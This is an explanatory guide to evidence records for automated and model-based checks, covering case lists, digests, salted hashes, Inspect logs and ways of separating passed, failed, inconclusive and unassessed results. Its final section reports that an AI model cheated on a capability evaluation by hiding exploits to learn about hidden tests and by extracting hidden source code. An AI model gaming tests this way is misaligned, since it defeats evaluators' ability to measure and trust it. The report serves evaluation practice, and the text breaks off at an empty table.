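# Evidence records for automated checks

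## What an evidence record is and what a reviewer does with it

An automated check is a procedure in which software examines many items and gives a result for each, without a person judging them. For example, a bank's program might compare every payment with a sanctions list, or a script might search a folder of contracts for missing signature dates. Each item is a case. Before they start, the people who run the check should list the cases they intend to cover. The cases on that list are in scope.

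An evidence record is everything that the people who run an automated check keep about one run so that a reviewer can examine it later. The reviewer is a person or body that did not run the check, such as a regulator, a customer's security team, or an engineer who has inherited the system. By the time of the review, the program may have changed and the staff may have left, so the reviewer must be able to understand the record without either.

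In some automated checks, called model-based checks, a language model decides the result or helps to decide it. This model is called the judge model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from government institutes that test AI systems, makes the same distinctions in slightly different terms. It defines an automated evaluation as one whose scoring involves no direct human judgement of individual test items, and it calls grading by a large language model "LLM-as-a-judge". A language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A judge model can also assess material that doesn't come from an AI system.

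### One thousand transcripts

Take an invented company that holds 1,000 transcripts of conversations between customers and its service staff. It wants to know which of them disclose personal data, for instance one customer's address given out to another. The rule is that a transcript must contain no such disclosure. A program sends the transcripts one at a time to a judge model, together with the rule, and the judge model can call a small look-up tool to find out whether a name or number belongs to a customer. The run ends like this:

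| Result | Transcripts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 850 | The judge model found no disclosure |
| Failed | 60 | The judge model found a disclosure |
| Inconclusive | 30 | The check finished but did not settle the question |
| Not assessed | 60 | The program never sent 40 because the budget ran out; 20 broke off in tool errors |

(That 60 transcripts failed and another 60 went unassessed is a coincidence. They are different transcripts.)

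A manager at this company will probably see a single summary score, such as "93% passed", which is the 850 passes divided by the 910 transcripts that either passed or failed. Dividing by all 1,000 transcripts gives 85%, which is equally correct. A reader can't work out from either figure that 30 transcripts were inconclusive and 60 were unassessed, or find out which ones failed. The International Network accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons but considers them insufficient on their own. It advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the model under test as it does its tasks and of the judge model as it grades them. The company isn't testing a model, so the transcripts take the place of the logs of the model under test.

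An ordinary software log isn't enough either. It lists events as the program runs, which helps the engineers who maintain the program find faults. The 20 transcripts that ended in tool errors would leave error lines in the log, but the 40 that the program never sent might leave no line at all. A reviewer with only the log would then count 960 transcripts and see no gap. The list of cases in scope would reveal the missing 40, because the company drew it up before the run and it doesn't depend on what the program did.

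Logs can also lack necessary context. The International Network warns that evaluators may find their logs impossible to interpret or reproduce later without the model version, the code version and the settings. It also recommends labelling each log with the purpose of the run, since a team typically does several small debugging runs before the one it reports. An evidence record therefore includes the list of cases, the material, the rule and settings, and the result for each case alongside the logs.

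The record does not have to be public. The company's record contains the addresses that the check was looking for, so the company would have good reason to show it to a reviewer in confidence. Evaluators of AI systems have a similar difficulty with dangerous material. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's intent and method, but for withholding details such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards.

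### Three tasks

The reviewer of the transcript run has to reproduce the result, count the unchecked transcripts, and verify that the record has not changed since the company made it. These tasks use different parts of the record, and a record can be excellent for one task and useless for another.

To reproduce the result, the reviewer does a rerun, which means running the same check again on the stored transcripts with the same rule and stated settings. For the bank's sanctions list, the two sets of results should agree exactly. A judge model may answer a few cases differently the second time, so the comparison has to allow for some differences. Suppose the company hands over the 940 transcripts on which the check finished, and the rerun again gives 850 passed, 60 failed and 30 inconclusive. The reviewer still cannot tell that the company set out to check 1,000. She would also miss it if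 someone had deliberately removed ten failed transcripts and their results from the folder, because the results for the remaining 930 would reproduce equally well.

Counting the unchecked cases is simpler. The reviewer compares the list of cases in scope with the list of results and looks for cases without a completed check. Here there are 60, because 940 of the 1,000 cases have completed checks. She needs only the transcript numbers and the results, not the transcript text, but the list of cases in scope must date from before the run. If the company compiled it afterwards from the cases the program had finished, she would find no unchecked cases, however many there were.

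Suppose the company deletes the text of all the transcripts after three months, as its privacy policy requires, and keeps a table of 1,000 numbers with a result beside each. The count is still correct, including the split between the 40 and the 20, but a reviewer can't rerun the check without the text. If an employee has meanwhile changed five results from "failed" to "passed", a reviewer can't detect this from the count, because the table still has 1,000 rows and 60 unassessed cases.

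For the task of verifying that nothing has changed, the usual instrument is a digest. A digest is a short value of fixed length that a hash function, which is a published calculation, produces from a file. The same file gives the same digest on any computer, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. With the widely used hash function SHA-256, two words that differ in a single character come out as follows:

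```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

A file with all 1,000 transcripts in it would also have a digest of 64 characters. The digest is far too short to hold a copy of the file, so nobody can restore a lost record from it. If the company gives the digest to an outsider on the day of the run, a reviewer can compute it again from the file a year later and see whether the two match, which is called an integrity check. The check is much weaker if the company keeps the only copy of the digest next to the file, because whoever edits the file can then replace the digest too. Hash chains and digital signatures are remedies for this problem.

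An integrity check can succeed on a nearly empty record. Suppose the company's file contains only the line "93% of transcripts passed", and the digest matches. The reviewer then knows that the line has not changed since the company wrote it, but she cannot use it to rerun any checks or count the unchecked transcripts. She also cannot tell whether the judge model was right, because the digest would match even if the recorded result were wrong.

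The order of the tasks depends partly on what the reviewer doubts. If she trusts the company but doubts its method, she can start with the rerun. If she suspects that someone has tampered with the material, it makes sense to start with the integrity check, because a rerun on altered transcripts costs money and resolves little.

### Where the practice comes from

People were asking how much a stranger needs from a record long before language models existed, and financial auditors have a worked-out answer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies on US securities markets. *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation, requires enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they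 concluded. This outsider must also be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both.

The standard's "experienced" reader has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the papers need not explain the basics of either. For the transcript run, the corresponding reader would know how model-based checks work and what counts as personal data, but would never have met the team. Such a reader lacks the team's memory of the work, and the PCAOB does not let that memory replace missing papers. When papers are missing and the auditor has to show that the work took place, a spoken explanation may clarify other written evidence but is not persuasive evidence by itself.

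In its background notes, the PCAOB traces the idea for the test to a US General Accounting Office documentation standard for government audits. The Federal Register (2004) printed the test's wording in July of that year, and the amended version of AS 1215 that takes effect on December 15, 2026 keeps it. The PCAOB uses "reviewer" more broadly than the definition above, to include supervisors on the audit team as well as successor auditors and outside inspectors.

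ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires technical records to contain enough information for a laboratory to repeat its work under conditions as close as possible to the original. The phrase "as close as possible" is realistic, because samples may decay and instruments may drift, and it also suits judge models fairly well.

Guidance specific to automated AI evaluation is recent and carries less authority. On January 30, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until March 31. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing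 and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary. NIST wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union formed the international network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that it took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes how much of that consensus reflected the American centre's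 own efforts, including its draft. According to UK AISI, the July guide is the network's first finished guidance on best practice and complements NIST AI 800-2 for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models). Because the guide builds on the NIST text, the two documents are not independent evidence of what good practice is. The version of the NIST text it links to is still the initial public draft.

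The International Network also limited the guide to automated evaluations that use existing tests, mostly of model capabilities, and left out the interpretation of results. The guide's advice on running an evaluation supports reproduction well because it calls for full logs, versions and settings. However, that advice includes no step for listing the items an evaluator never ran or for showing later that the logs are unaltered.

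The auditors' rules go further on both points. Under AS 1215, an auditor who inspects documents should identify which ones. For a sample, the auditor can list individual check numbers or give a selection rule, such as every 40th invoice in a named sales journal, starting from number 452. A reader who has the journal can use that rule to work out which invoices the auditor did not inspect. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to delete or discard documentation once the final set is due, though they may add to it. AS 1215 prescribes no technical test for whether anyone has broken this prohibition, but a digest can provide one.

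## Recording the material examined and the check that was applied

To repeat the check on a single transcript, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the judge model received and what the program did with its reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to keep the provider's name, the prompt templates and the scoring configurations, in addition to the task logs, judge logs, versions and settings mentioned earlier. A company that checks its own transcripts needs to record a few more fields, mostly about the material, because nobody else has a copy of it.

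### The material

Each transcript needs a case identifier that never changes, such as T-0417. The reviewer uses it to connect the entry in the list of cases in scope with the stored text, the judge model's reply and the result. A spreadsheet row number is not a reliable identifier because it can change when somebody sorts the spreadsheet.

The record also needs the exact text the program sent to the judge model, which may differ from the transcript in the company's files. For example, programs often shorten long texts to fit a model's length limit. If the disclosure came near the end of a long call, the program may have cut it before sending the text, and the result would then be a pass. A reviewer who had only the original transcript would think the judge model had missed an obvious disclosure. The shortened text would show her that the model never received it.

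If the input is too large to copy, as a call recording might be, the record can instead contain the file's location and digest. The reviewer uses the location to find the file and the digest to confirm that it is the one the program read. Hash functions work on bytes, so converting the file to another character encoding or saving it in an editor that alters the line endings changes the digest, even if the words stay the same. It's best to compute the digest from the file as the program read it and to keep that file unchanged afterwards.

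The dataset version identifies the whole collection. For evaluations, the International Network recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. The company could number its transcript exports the same way. A reviewer could then tell whether two runs covered the same collection, as long as the maintainer remembered to update the number. A digest of the complete export would show a change even if the maintainer forgot.

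### The check

The one-sentence rule in the transcript run doesn't give a judge model enough detail. For example, it leaves open whether reading a customer's own address back to her counts as a disclosure, or whether saying her first name does. The company has to settle such questions in a rubric, a written set of criteria for applying the rule. The record should contain the rubric as it stood when the check ran, because a reviewer can't tell whether a result was correct without knowing which criteria applied.

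The full prompt is a separate field. The program builds it from a template, the rubric, the transcript and a description of the look-up tool. If the company keeps only the template, the reviewer has to trust that the program filled it in correctly. A misspelt placeholder could mean that the judge model received the word "transcript" instead of the actual transcript in all thousand prompts, and it might well have reported no disclosure each time.

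The record needs the judge model's name, dated version and provider. The provider matters because several companies may serve the same model, and the International Network warns that their versions can have materially different capabilities. One provider may accept shorter inputs than another, or may use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Bugs in the serving software can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate results. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can record a digest of the model file, which identifies the model more exactly than any name.

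Inference settings control how the model produces its reply. They include the maximum length of the reply, the reasoning effort, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A low maximum length can cut off a reply before the judge model gives its verdict. The company should also record the settings it left at their defaults, since a provider may change a default later. The network also asks evaluators to document whether the model's safeguards were on or off. Safeguards could affect the transcript run too, because a judge model with strict safeguards might refuse to discuss someone's address.

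The code commit identifies the version of the program. Developers usually keep code in Git, which stores successive versions and gives each one an identifier called a commit hash. Git computes the hash from the contents, so it works much like a digest. The software environment is everything else the program needs to run, mainly the programming language and packages, with their versions. An update to a package that splits text into pieces could change what the judge model receives even if the company's own code stays the same.

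### The reply, the result and the run

The judge model returns text, which code called a parser converts into a result. Suppose the reply reads: "FAIL. The agent reads out a neighbour's phone number. The rest of the call would PASS." A parser that looks for the last word in capitals records a pass. If the record includes the raw output and the parser, the reviewer can find this mistake without calling the judge model again. She can also run a corrected parser over all 940 stored replies with very little compute, and variation in the judge model's output won't affect the results.

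The start and finish times of each case help the reviewer identify which state of the customer database the look-up tool consulted. This matters because a phone number that belonged to nobody in March may belong to a customer in June. The times may also help to explain errors. If all 20 tool errors occurred within the same four minutes, the cause was probably an outage rather than something in those transcripts.

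The operator is the person who started the run or, for a scheduled job, the person responsible for it. A reviewer can question the operator and see whether the operator had an interest in the outcome, as the head of the customer service team would.

The last field is the purpose of the run, such as debugging or final. The International Network tells evaluators to try out prompts and settings on separate data from that used for the final results, and to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. If the company's engineers had written five versions of the prompt, run each on the same 1,000 transcripts and reported the one with the fewest failures, the record of the reported run would look normal. A reviewer would discover the selection only from records of the other four runs or from a log of the changes.

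### What Inspect stores

Evaluators don't have to assemble all this by hand. Inspect is a software framework from UK AISI for running evaluations of language models. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task, even if the task fails or someone interrupts it. The top level of the log holds the status of the run, its configuration, the aggregate results, usage statistics and any error that stopped it. Below that is an entry for each case, which Inspect calls a sample. The log covers most of the fields above:

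| Field | International Network | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Not listed | Yes |
| Exact input | In the task logs | Yes |
| Dataset version | Version labels for evaluations | Task version; dataset name, location and size, but no dataset version or digest |
| Rubric and prompt | Prompt templates, scoring configuration | Messages to the model, scorers and their arguments |
| Model and provider | Version and provider | Model name, any custom server address |
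| Inference settings | Yes | Yes, including changes during the run |
| Code and environment | Commit hash | Commit hash, package versions |
| Raw output | In the task and judge logs | Yes, but few raw exchanges with the provider by default |
| Parser | Scoring configuration | Scorers and their arguments |
| Time | Timestamps, as an example of metadata | Start and finish of the run and of each sample |
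| Operator | Not listed | No field of its own |
| Purpose | Tags | Free-text tags |

Inspect's log is more detailed than the network's list in some places. Along with the commit hash, it stores a flag called "dirty", which is true if the folder contained uncommitted changes or untracked files when the run began. If the flag is true, a reviewer who restores the commit may not get the exact code that ran.

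Inspect doesn't automatically record the operator, which is a little odd because it does record an author when someone edits a score afterwards or changes a setting during a run. A team can add the operator's name and a digest of the dataset to the general metadata field, but must remember to do so.

Inspect keeps the messages and the model's output for every sample in its own format. By default, it keeps the raw requests and responses exchanged with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Inspect's developers consider this enough to verify that the requests have the expected form, and it saves the storage that logging every call would take. In the transcript run, a reviewer could therefore confirm that the first few requests were in order, but for T-0417 she would have to rely on Inspect's own version of the exchange. The option `--log-model-api`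 makes Inspect keep all the raw requests and responses. For 1,000 calls the extra storage is probably small, so the company might as well switch the option on.

Inspect can also use a log to configure a new run. The command `inspect log export-config` reads the log and writes a file with the task, the model, the generation settings, the solver (the component that produces the answers) and the evaluation settings. Running `inspect eval` with the option `--run-config` then starts an evaluation from that file, so the reviewer doesn't have to copy dozens of settings by hand and risk getting one wrong. The file records only the configuration, so she still has to restore the right commit, install the recorded package versions and obtain the same dataset. If the task loads its data from a location where the contents have since changed, the same configuration will start a different check.

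### Naming files by digest

Software engineers faced this problem before it arose with language models, and two of their formats can attach a digest to each file. The standards body OASIS maintains the first, SARIF, whose current edition is *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata01* (2023). Development teams often use several static-analysis tools, which search code for faults without running it. Each tool has its own output format, so OASIS created SARIF to let teams combine the results. The second format comes from in-toto, a project for documenting how people build and check software. An in-toto attestation is a statement about one or more files, for instance that they passed a certain test.

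For a file with one transcript in it, the relevant parts would look roughly like this, with an invented and shortened digest:

```
SARIF     {"location": {"uri": "T-0417.txt"},
           "hashes": {"sha-256": "9c41...e7b2"}, "length": 6120}

in-toto   {"name": "T-0417.txt",
           "digest": {"sha256": "9c41...e7b2"}}
```

The two entries are nearly the same. Both name the hash function, because readers need to know it to recompute the digest, and both can hold digests from several functions. In a mailing-list discussion of SARIF's rules, OASIS's *Change draft for #107 (hash functions)*, one participant wrote that exchange between tools mostly depends on SHA-256 being commonly available, with other functions optional. If one tool produced only SHA-256 digests and another only SHA-512 digests, nobody could match their files by digest.

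The formats use the digest for different purposes. A SARIF file describes one or more runs of a tool, and the digest is an extra detail about a file the tool handled. The documentation of a SARIF code library on pkg.go.dev shows that the software omits the hashes field when it is empty, so a SARIF file may identify its material by location alone. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the attestation begins with its subject, a required list of files with names and digests, followed by the type of claim and the claim itself. The digest ties the claim to the file, so a reviewer can still match the two after somebody renames the file.

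A SARIF report doesn't necessarily list every file the tool examined. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, reports from CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, have an entry for every file that a result refers to. A file in which CodeQL found nothing may therefore have no entry. If the company used a report like this for its transcripts, the report would list the 60 that failed, with their digests, but might omit the 850 that passed.

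### Names that move

Even in-toto's format doesn't always require a digest. Besides its subject, an attestation can mention other resources, such as the inputs to a test. *package v1*, the documentation of a code library for the format, allows these resources to be mutable and to be described by an address alone. An address identifies whatever is there at the moment, and several other names common in evidence records work the same way.

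Model names, for example, vary between sources. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected published evaluation results from many sources for *Evaluation Cards*, they found that one model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The name "gpt-4-0613" refers to one version, dated June 13, while "gpt-4" is an alias that a provider can redirect to a newer version without any change in the customer's code. They built a table that maps such variants to one stable identifier, which helps to group results but can't restore a date that nobody wrote down. The company should record both the name that its program requested and any version that the provider reports in its reply. A different model may also answer in place of the one requested, and Inspect has a field for such fallbacks in each sample.

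Datasets have a similar problem. If the company's program reads a file called "transcripts_latest" and another program overwrites that file every night, the name in the record will refer to different transcripts by the next morning. Inspect's log would reduce this problem because it includes each sample's input. But for any extra files that come with a sample, the log has only a list without digests.

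A live web page can change between visits and may look different from another country, so someone who checks whether 500 companies have an opt-out link in their privacy notices should save each page as it arrived, with the time and a digest. In the transcript run, the customer database can also change. The record should contain the look-up tool's replies, since a reviewer who repeats a query months later may get a different answer.

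Automatic case numbers are a less obvious source of error. If a dataset has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the samples in order. When a user retries an interrupted run, Inspect uses these numbers to find and reuse the samples it has already completed. If the order of the transcripts has changed since the run, some transcripts get another's result. The new number 17, for example, gets the old number 17's result. The total still comes to 1,000, so counting the results doesn't reveal the error. Inspect issues a warning and reuses nothing if it detects its own shuffle function, but this safeguard doesn't apply if the user's code shuffles the data in some other way. Giving each transcript an explicit identifier before the run prevents the problem.

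### Material that cannot be shared

An ordinary digest is enough for public files. For example, OASIS's *sarif v2.1.0 errata01 os manifest* lists digests for the documents and schemas in the SARIF release, so anyone who downloads a file can check it against the list.

The company can't publish its transcripts, but it can keep a complete copy in a restricted store, which reviewers may consult in confidence, and publish only a digest of each transcript. The digest would commit the company to the exact text, but it could still reveal that text. Although nobody can in practice work back from a digest to the text, anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the published digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" always begins with 2cf24dba, so a person who has seen the two together can recognise the word from its digest.

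Short texts are therefore easy to recover. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, and a computer that calculates 10 million digests a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. Longer texts are safe only if they are hard to guess as a whole. Suppose an employee has a copy of a transcript with the address blacked out and knows the customer lives in a town with 50,000 addresses. He can insert each address in turn and compute the digest until one matches the published value, probably within seconds.

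To prevent this, the company can add a salt, which is a long random value, to the text before it computes the digest:

published digest = SHA-256(salt + text)

The plus sign means that the salt and the text are joined end to end in a single file. A salt of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the employee would have to try all of them for each address. The company stores the salt with the restricted copy. A reviewer who receives both can compute the digest and compare it with the published one, but the digest is no help to anyone else.

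The salt has to stay secret, unlike the salts used in password storage. Websites usually keep the salt beside the password's digest, because its main purpose there is to stop an attacker from testing one guess against many accounts at once. It does little to protect a single weak password. If the company published its salts, the employee would again need only 50,000 attempts. Each transcript also needs its own salt. If transcripts shared a salt, identical transcripts would have identical digests, and a reviewer who received the salt for one transcript could start guessing at the others.

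If the company loses the salt for a published digest, no one can match the text to that digest again, even with a perfect copy. The company also has to review the other fields before it publishes anything, because a judge model that finds a disclosure will often quote it, and the raw output then contains the address that the salt was protecting.

### What published evaluations leave out

Few published evaluations of AI models include fields like these. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary sheet for evaluation results and tried to fill it in for three models from public information. The easiest was OLMo 2, which comes from a project that emphasizes openness. Even for that model, they often had to consult other papers and websites to find out which metric a score used, and the developers had published only a single average for six safety datasets.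 The sheet for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability benchmarks, five of them without a metric. The sheet for Gemini Flash 2.0 lists 13, and they could find neither the metric nor the prompting method for any of them. Three models are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and Dhar and colleagues call their cases illustrative.

Reuel and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields they considered the minimum for a rerun. For an ordinary benchmark, that minimum is only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the reply. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the maximum length from 95.6%. Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps,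 need three more fields, and two of those were missing every time.

Both the model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic fields, while the outside evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues also checked the documentation of each of the 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 fields. The median benchmark documented 10.7% of those fields.

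These figures cover only published information, so they don't show that evaluators keep no records. A team that uses Inspect has the temperature in its log whether or not it publishes it. Some gaps may also come from how the data was collected, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the catalogue that supplied much of the documentation. Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. Unpublished records are of little use to an outside reader, who can't rerun an evaluation with settings that exist only in someone else's log.

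### A record for one transcript

The company's entry for T-0417, one of the 60 transcripts that failed, could look like this. All the values are invented, and the digests are shortened.

```
case        T-0417, on the scope list of 2026-09-01
input       T-0417.txt in restricted store, 6,120 bytes, sent in full
            salted digest (SHA-256) 8d02...b6e1, salt in restricted store
dataset     service-transcripts 1.2.0
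rubric      personal-data rubric 3.1, text attached
prompt      template 14, completed prompt in restricted store
model       requested: judge-m    reported: judge-m-2026-06-18
provider    Example Cloud
settings    temperature 0, maximum reply 800 tokens, safeguards on
code        commit 5be1...77d0, no uncommitted changes
packages    list attached
tool reply  "number belongs to another customer"
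raw output  "The agent reads out another customer's number. FAIL"
parser      verdict-parser 2.0, reads the last word
result      failed
time        2026-09-14, 10:22:31 to 10:22:39 UTC
operator    scheduled job, M. Hale responsible
purpose     final run
```

The company would show this entry to a reviewer in confidence and publish only the salted digest. About half of the lines are the same for every transcript, so in practice the company would store them once for the whole run and give each case a reference to them. The entries for the 40 transcripts that the program never sent would have no completed prompt, reply or times, but would still have the case and input lines.

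## Separating passed, failed, inconclusive and not-assessed results

T-0417 was easy to classify because the judge model replied "FAIL" and the parser read the word correctly. Other transcripts are harder. The judge model may refuse to answer, run out of time, or reply that it can't tell. The company needs a fixed way of turning each of these events into a result, and four questions are enough for one case and one rule:

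| Question | Result if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the program start the check on this case? | Not assessed |
| 2. Did the check run to its end? | Not assessed |
| 3. Does the rule apply to this case? | Not applicable |
| 4. Does the evidence settle whether the case meets the rule? | Inconclusive |

The program stops at the first "no". If all four answers are yes, the case has passed or failed. In the transcript run, 40 transcripts stopped at question 1, 20 at question 2 and 30 at question 4. The other 910 passed or failed. "The check" in question 2 means the whole procedure, from sending the transcript to reading the verdict from the reply. Each unassessed case should also have a reason beside it, such as "budget" or "tool error".

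No transcript stopped at question 3, because any conversation can break a rule against disclosing personal data. Suppose the company adds a rule that agents must confirm a caller's identity before they discuss an account. This rule doesn't apply to calls that are only about opening hours. If a team takes 100 calls, 80 of them only about opening hours, and confirms the caller's identity in 10 of the other 20, its pass rate is 50%. If the company recorded those 80 calls as passes, the rate would be 90%.

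Sometimes the program can answer question 3 before it runs the check, for example from the menu option the caller chose. It can then record "not applicable" without calling the judge model.

### Five existing vocabularies

Other fields defined result categories long before anyone used judge models. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* defines nine results for XCCDF, a format for checklists of computer security settings. W3C's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema* defines five standard outcomes for EARL, a vocabulary for exchanging test results, mainly between tools that test websites for accessibility. TTCN-3, a language for testing communication protocols, has five verdicts. ETSI's *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (2021) defines the core of the language. SARIF, the static-analysis format, has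 a field called "kind" with six values. JUnit is a framework for testing Java programs, and many other tools write reports in its associated XML format.

| Result | XCCDF | EARL | TTCN-3 | SARIF kind | JUnit report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | pass | passed | pass | pass | No mark |
| Failed | fail | failed | fail | fail | failure |
| Inconclusive | No equivalent | cantTell | inconc | open, review | No equivalent |
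| Not assessed | error, unknown, notchecked | untested | none, error | No equivalent | error, skipped |
| Not applicable | notapplicable | inapplicable | No equivalent | notApplicable | skipped |
| Other | notselected, informational, fixed | | | informational | |

EARL matches the four questions most closely. W3C published it as a Working Group Note because the group's charter had ended and EARL had too few implementations to become a full Recommendation.

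XCCDF divides unassessed cases by cause. "Error" means that the checking engine could not finish, for example because it lacked the privileges to read a setting. "Unknown" covers output that the testing tool could not interpret, and "notchecked" is mostly for rules that have no usable check. XCCDF has no result for a check that finished and left the question open, perhaps because a computer setting is usually either right or wrong. (These definitions are from the text of September 2011, which Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) replaced with an update the following March.)

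SARIF divides inconclusive cases by what should happen next. In the discussion of OASIS's *Change draft for #317*, a participant explained that a tool based on mathematical proof reports "open" when it detects no violation but can't prove there is none. The user should then add assertions (statements about how the program behaves) until the tool can decide. "Review" means that a person has to examine the result. None of SARIF's six result kinds means that the tool stopped before finishing.

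In a JUnit report, a test counts as passed if its entry has no failure, error or skip mark. If a program writes the entry for a failed test but loses the mark, the test therefore appears to have passed. The "error" mark is ambiguous too, because it may result from an unexpected fault in either the tested program or the test.

Carroll (2007) had a similar difficulty with EARL. His software occasionally crashed while he was testing it, and he found no outcome for a crash. He guessed that the difference between a crash and an ordinary failure wasn't important for testing, and noted that he could add a comment to the result. Treating a crash as a failure is reasonable when the tested software crashes, since it hasn't done what the test required. But if the checking program crashes, the result should be "not assessed", because the crash is no evidence about the case.

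### What a conversion to pass and fail loses

Programs often convert results from one vocabulary to another, which may have fewer categories. In GitLab's *SARIF "kind" not handled*, a developer reported that a project that reads SARIF results ignored the "kind" field, so it recorded results as vulnerabilities regardless of kind. The developer proposed recording a vulnerability for "fail", "open" and "review", but not for "pass", "informational" or "notApplicable".

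Leaving passed and not-applicable results off the list would remove the false alarms, and keeping unresolved questions on it is the cautious choice. However, a reader of the converted list can't tell a proven violation from a question that the tool couldn't resolve. They also can't tell whether a missing entry means that the code passed or that the rule did not apply.

The company would have the same problem with its transcripts, because each result needs different work. It has to deal with the disclosures in the 60 failed transcripts, ask someone to read the 30 inconclusive ones, and run the check again on the 60 unassessed ones. If a converter turns everything except a pass into a failure, the company gets 150 "failures" and has to open each one to find out what to do with it. If the converter reports only failures and counts every other transcript as a pass, 940 transcripts seem to have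 passed, although the check produced no verdict on 90 of them.

### Refusals, unreadable answers, timeouts and doubts

In an evaluation of an AI system, the right result to record for a refusal or timeout depends on whether it came from the judge model or the model under test.

If the judge model refuses because of its safeguards, it has not applied the rule, so the company should record the transcript as not assessed, give "judge refused" as the reason and keep the reply. Dropping these transcripts would probably make the result look better than it is, because transcripts that contain an address are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

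A refusal by the model under test is the behaviour that the check examines. It is a pass if the rule is that the model must decline requests for weapons instructions, and a failure if the task is to solve an equation. Inspect displays a count of refusals on the screen during a run, but someone reviewing the run later won't have seen it. The `--log-refusals` option also logs refusals as warnings, so it makes sense to switch it on before the run.

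A check is left incomplete at its last step if the parser can't interpret the judge model's reply. Suppose the parser looks for the word PASS or FAIL and the model replies, "The transcript complies with the rule." A person would read this as a pass, but the parser can't. The company should record "not assessed" with the reason "unreadable reply". It can settle the case later by correcting the parser or having someone read the stored reply.

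Scorers often mark an answer wrong when they cannot extract it from the tested model's reply. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows an Inspect log in which this happened on a couple of questions. The model may have been wrong, or it may have given the right answer in an unexpected format. Even after extraction, a scorer may fail to recognise that "1,242" and "1242.00" are the same number. UK AISI advises scorer developers to store the extracted answer and an explanation with each score. A reviewer can then look for "incorrect" scores with an empty answer field and read the full replies. Evaluators may decide to fail every answer in the wrong format, but they should state that rule in advance.

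If the judge model times out, the transcript is not assessed, and the record should include the time limit. A timeout counts as a failure only when the deadline is part of the rule, such as when a customer service program must answer within two seconds.

A reviewer can't rely on a run's overall status to find cases that were interrupted. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, a user who recovers the log of a crashed Inspect run can choose how to treat samples that were in progress. By default, Inspect marks them as cancelled, and a later retry runs them again. The other setting treats them as terminated by the operator, and the recovered log can then have the status "success" even though those samples never finished. The user can set a maximum number or proportion of such samples, above which Inspect won't recover the log.

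The judge model may also return "can't tell". Suppose an agent says, "It's the usual address, number 14", and nothing in the transcript shows whose address that is. The check worked but the evidence is insufficient, so the result is inconclusive. A rerun probably won't help, but a person with access to the customer's account might find the answer. W3C similarly notes that its undetermined outcome usually arises when an automated test needs human judgement.

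The prompt has to offer "cannot tell" as an answer, because a judge model limited to PASS or FAIL will choose one of them for number 14 too. But a judge model could then use "cannot tell" for every difficult transcript, so the rubric should explain what counts as insufficient evidence, ideally with an example.

### When the tested system exploits the test

Sometimes a check reports a pass because the tested system found a way around the task. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

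METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

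| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
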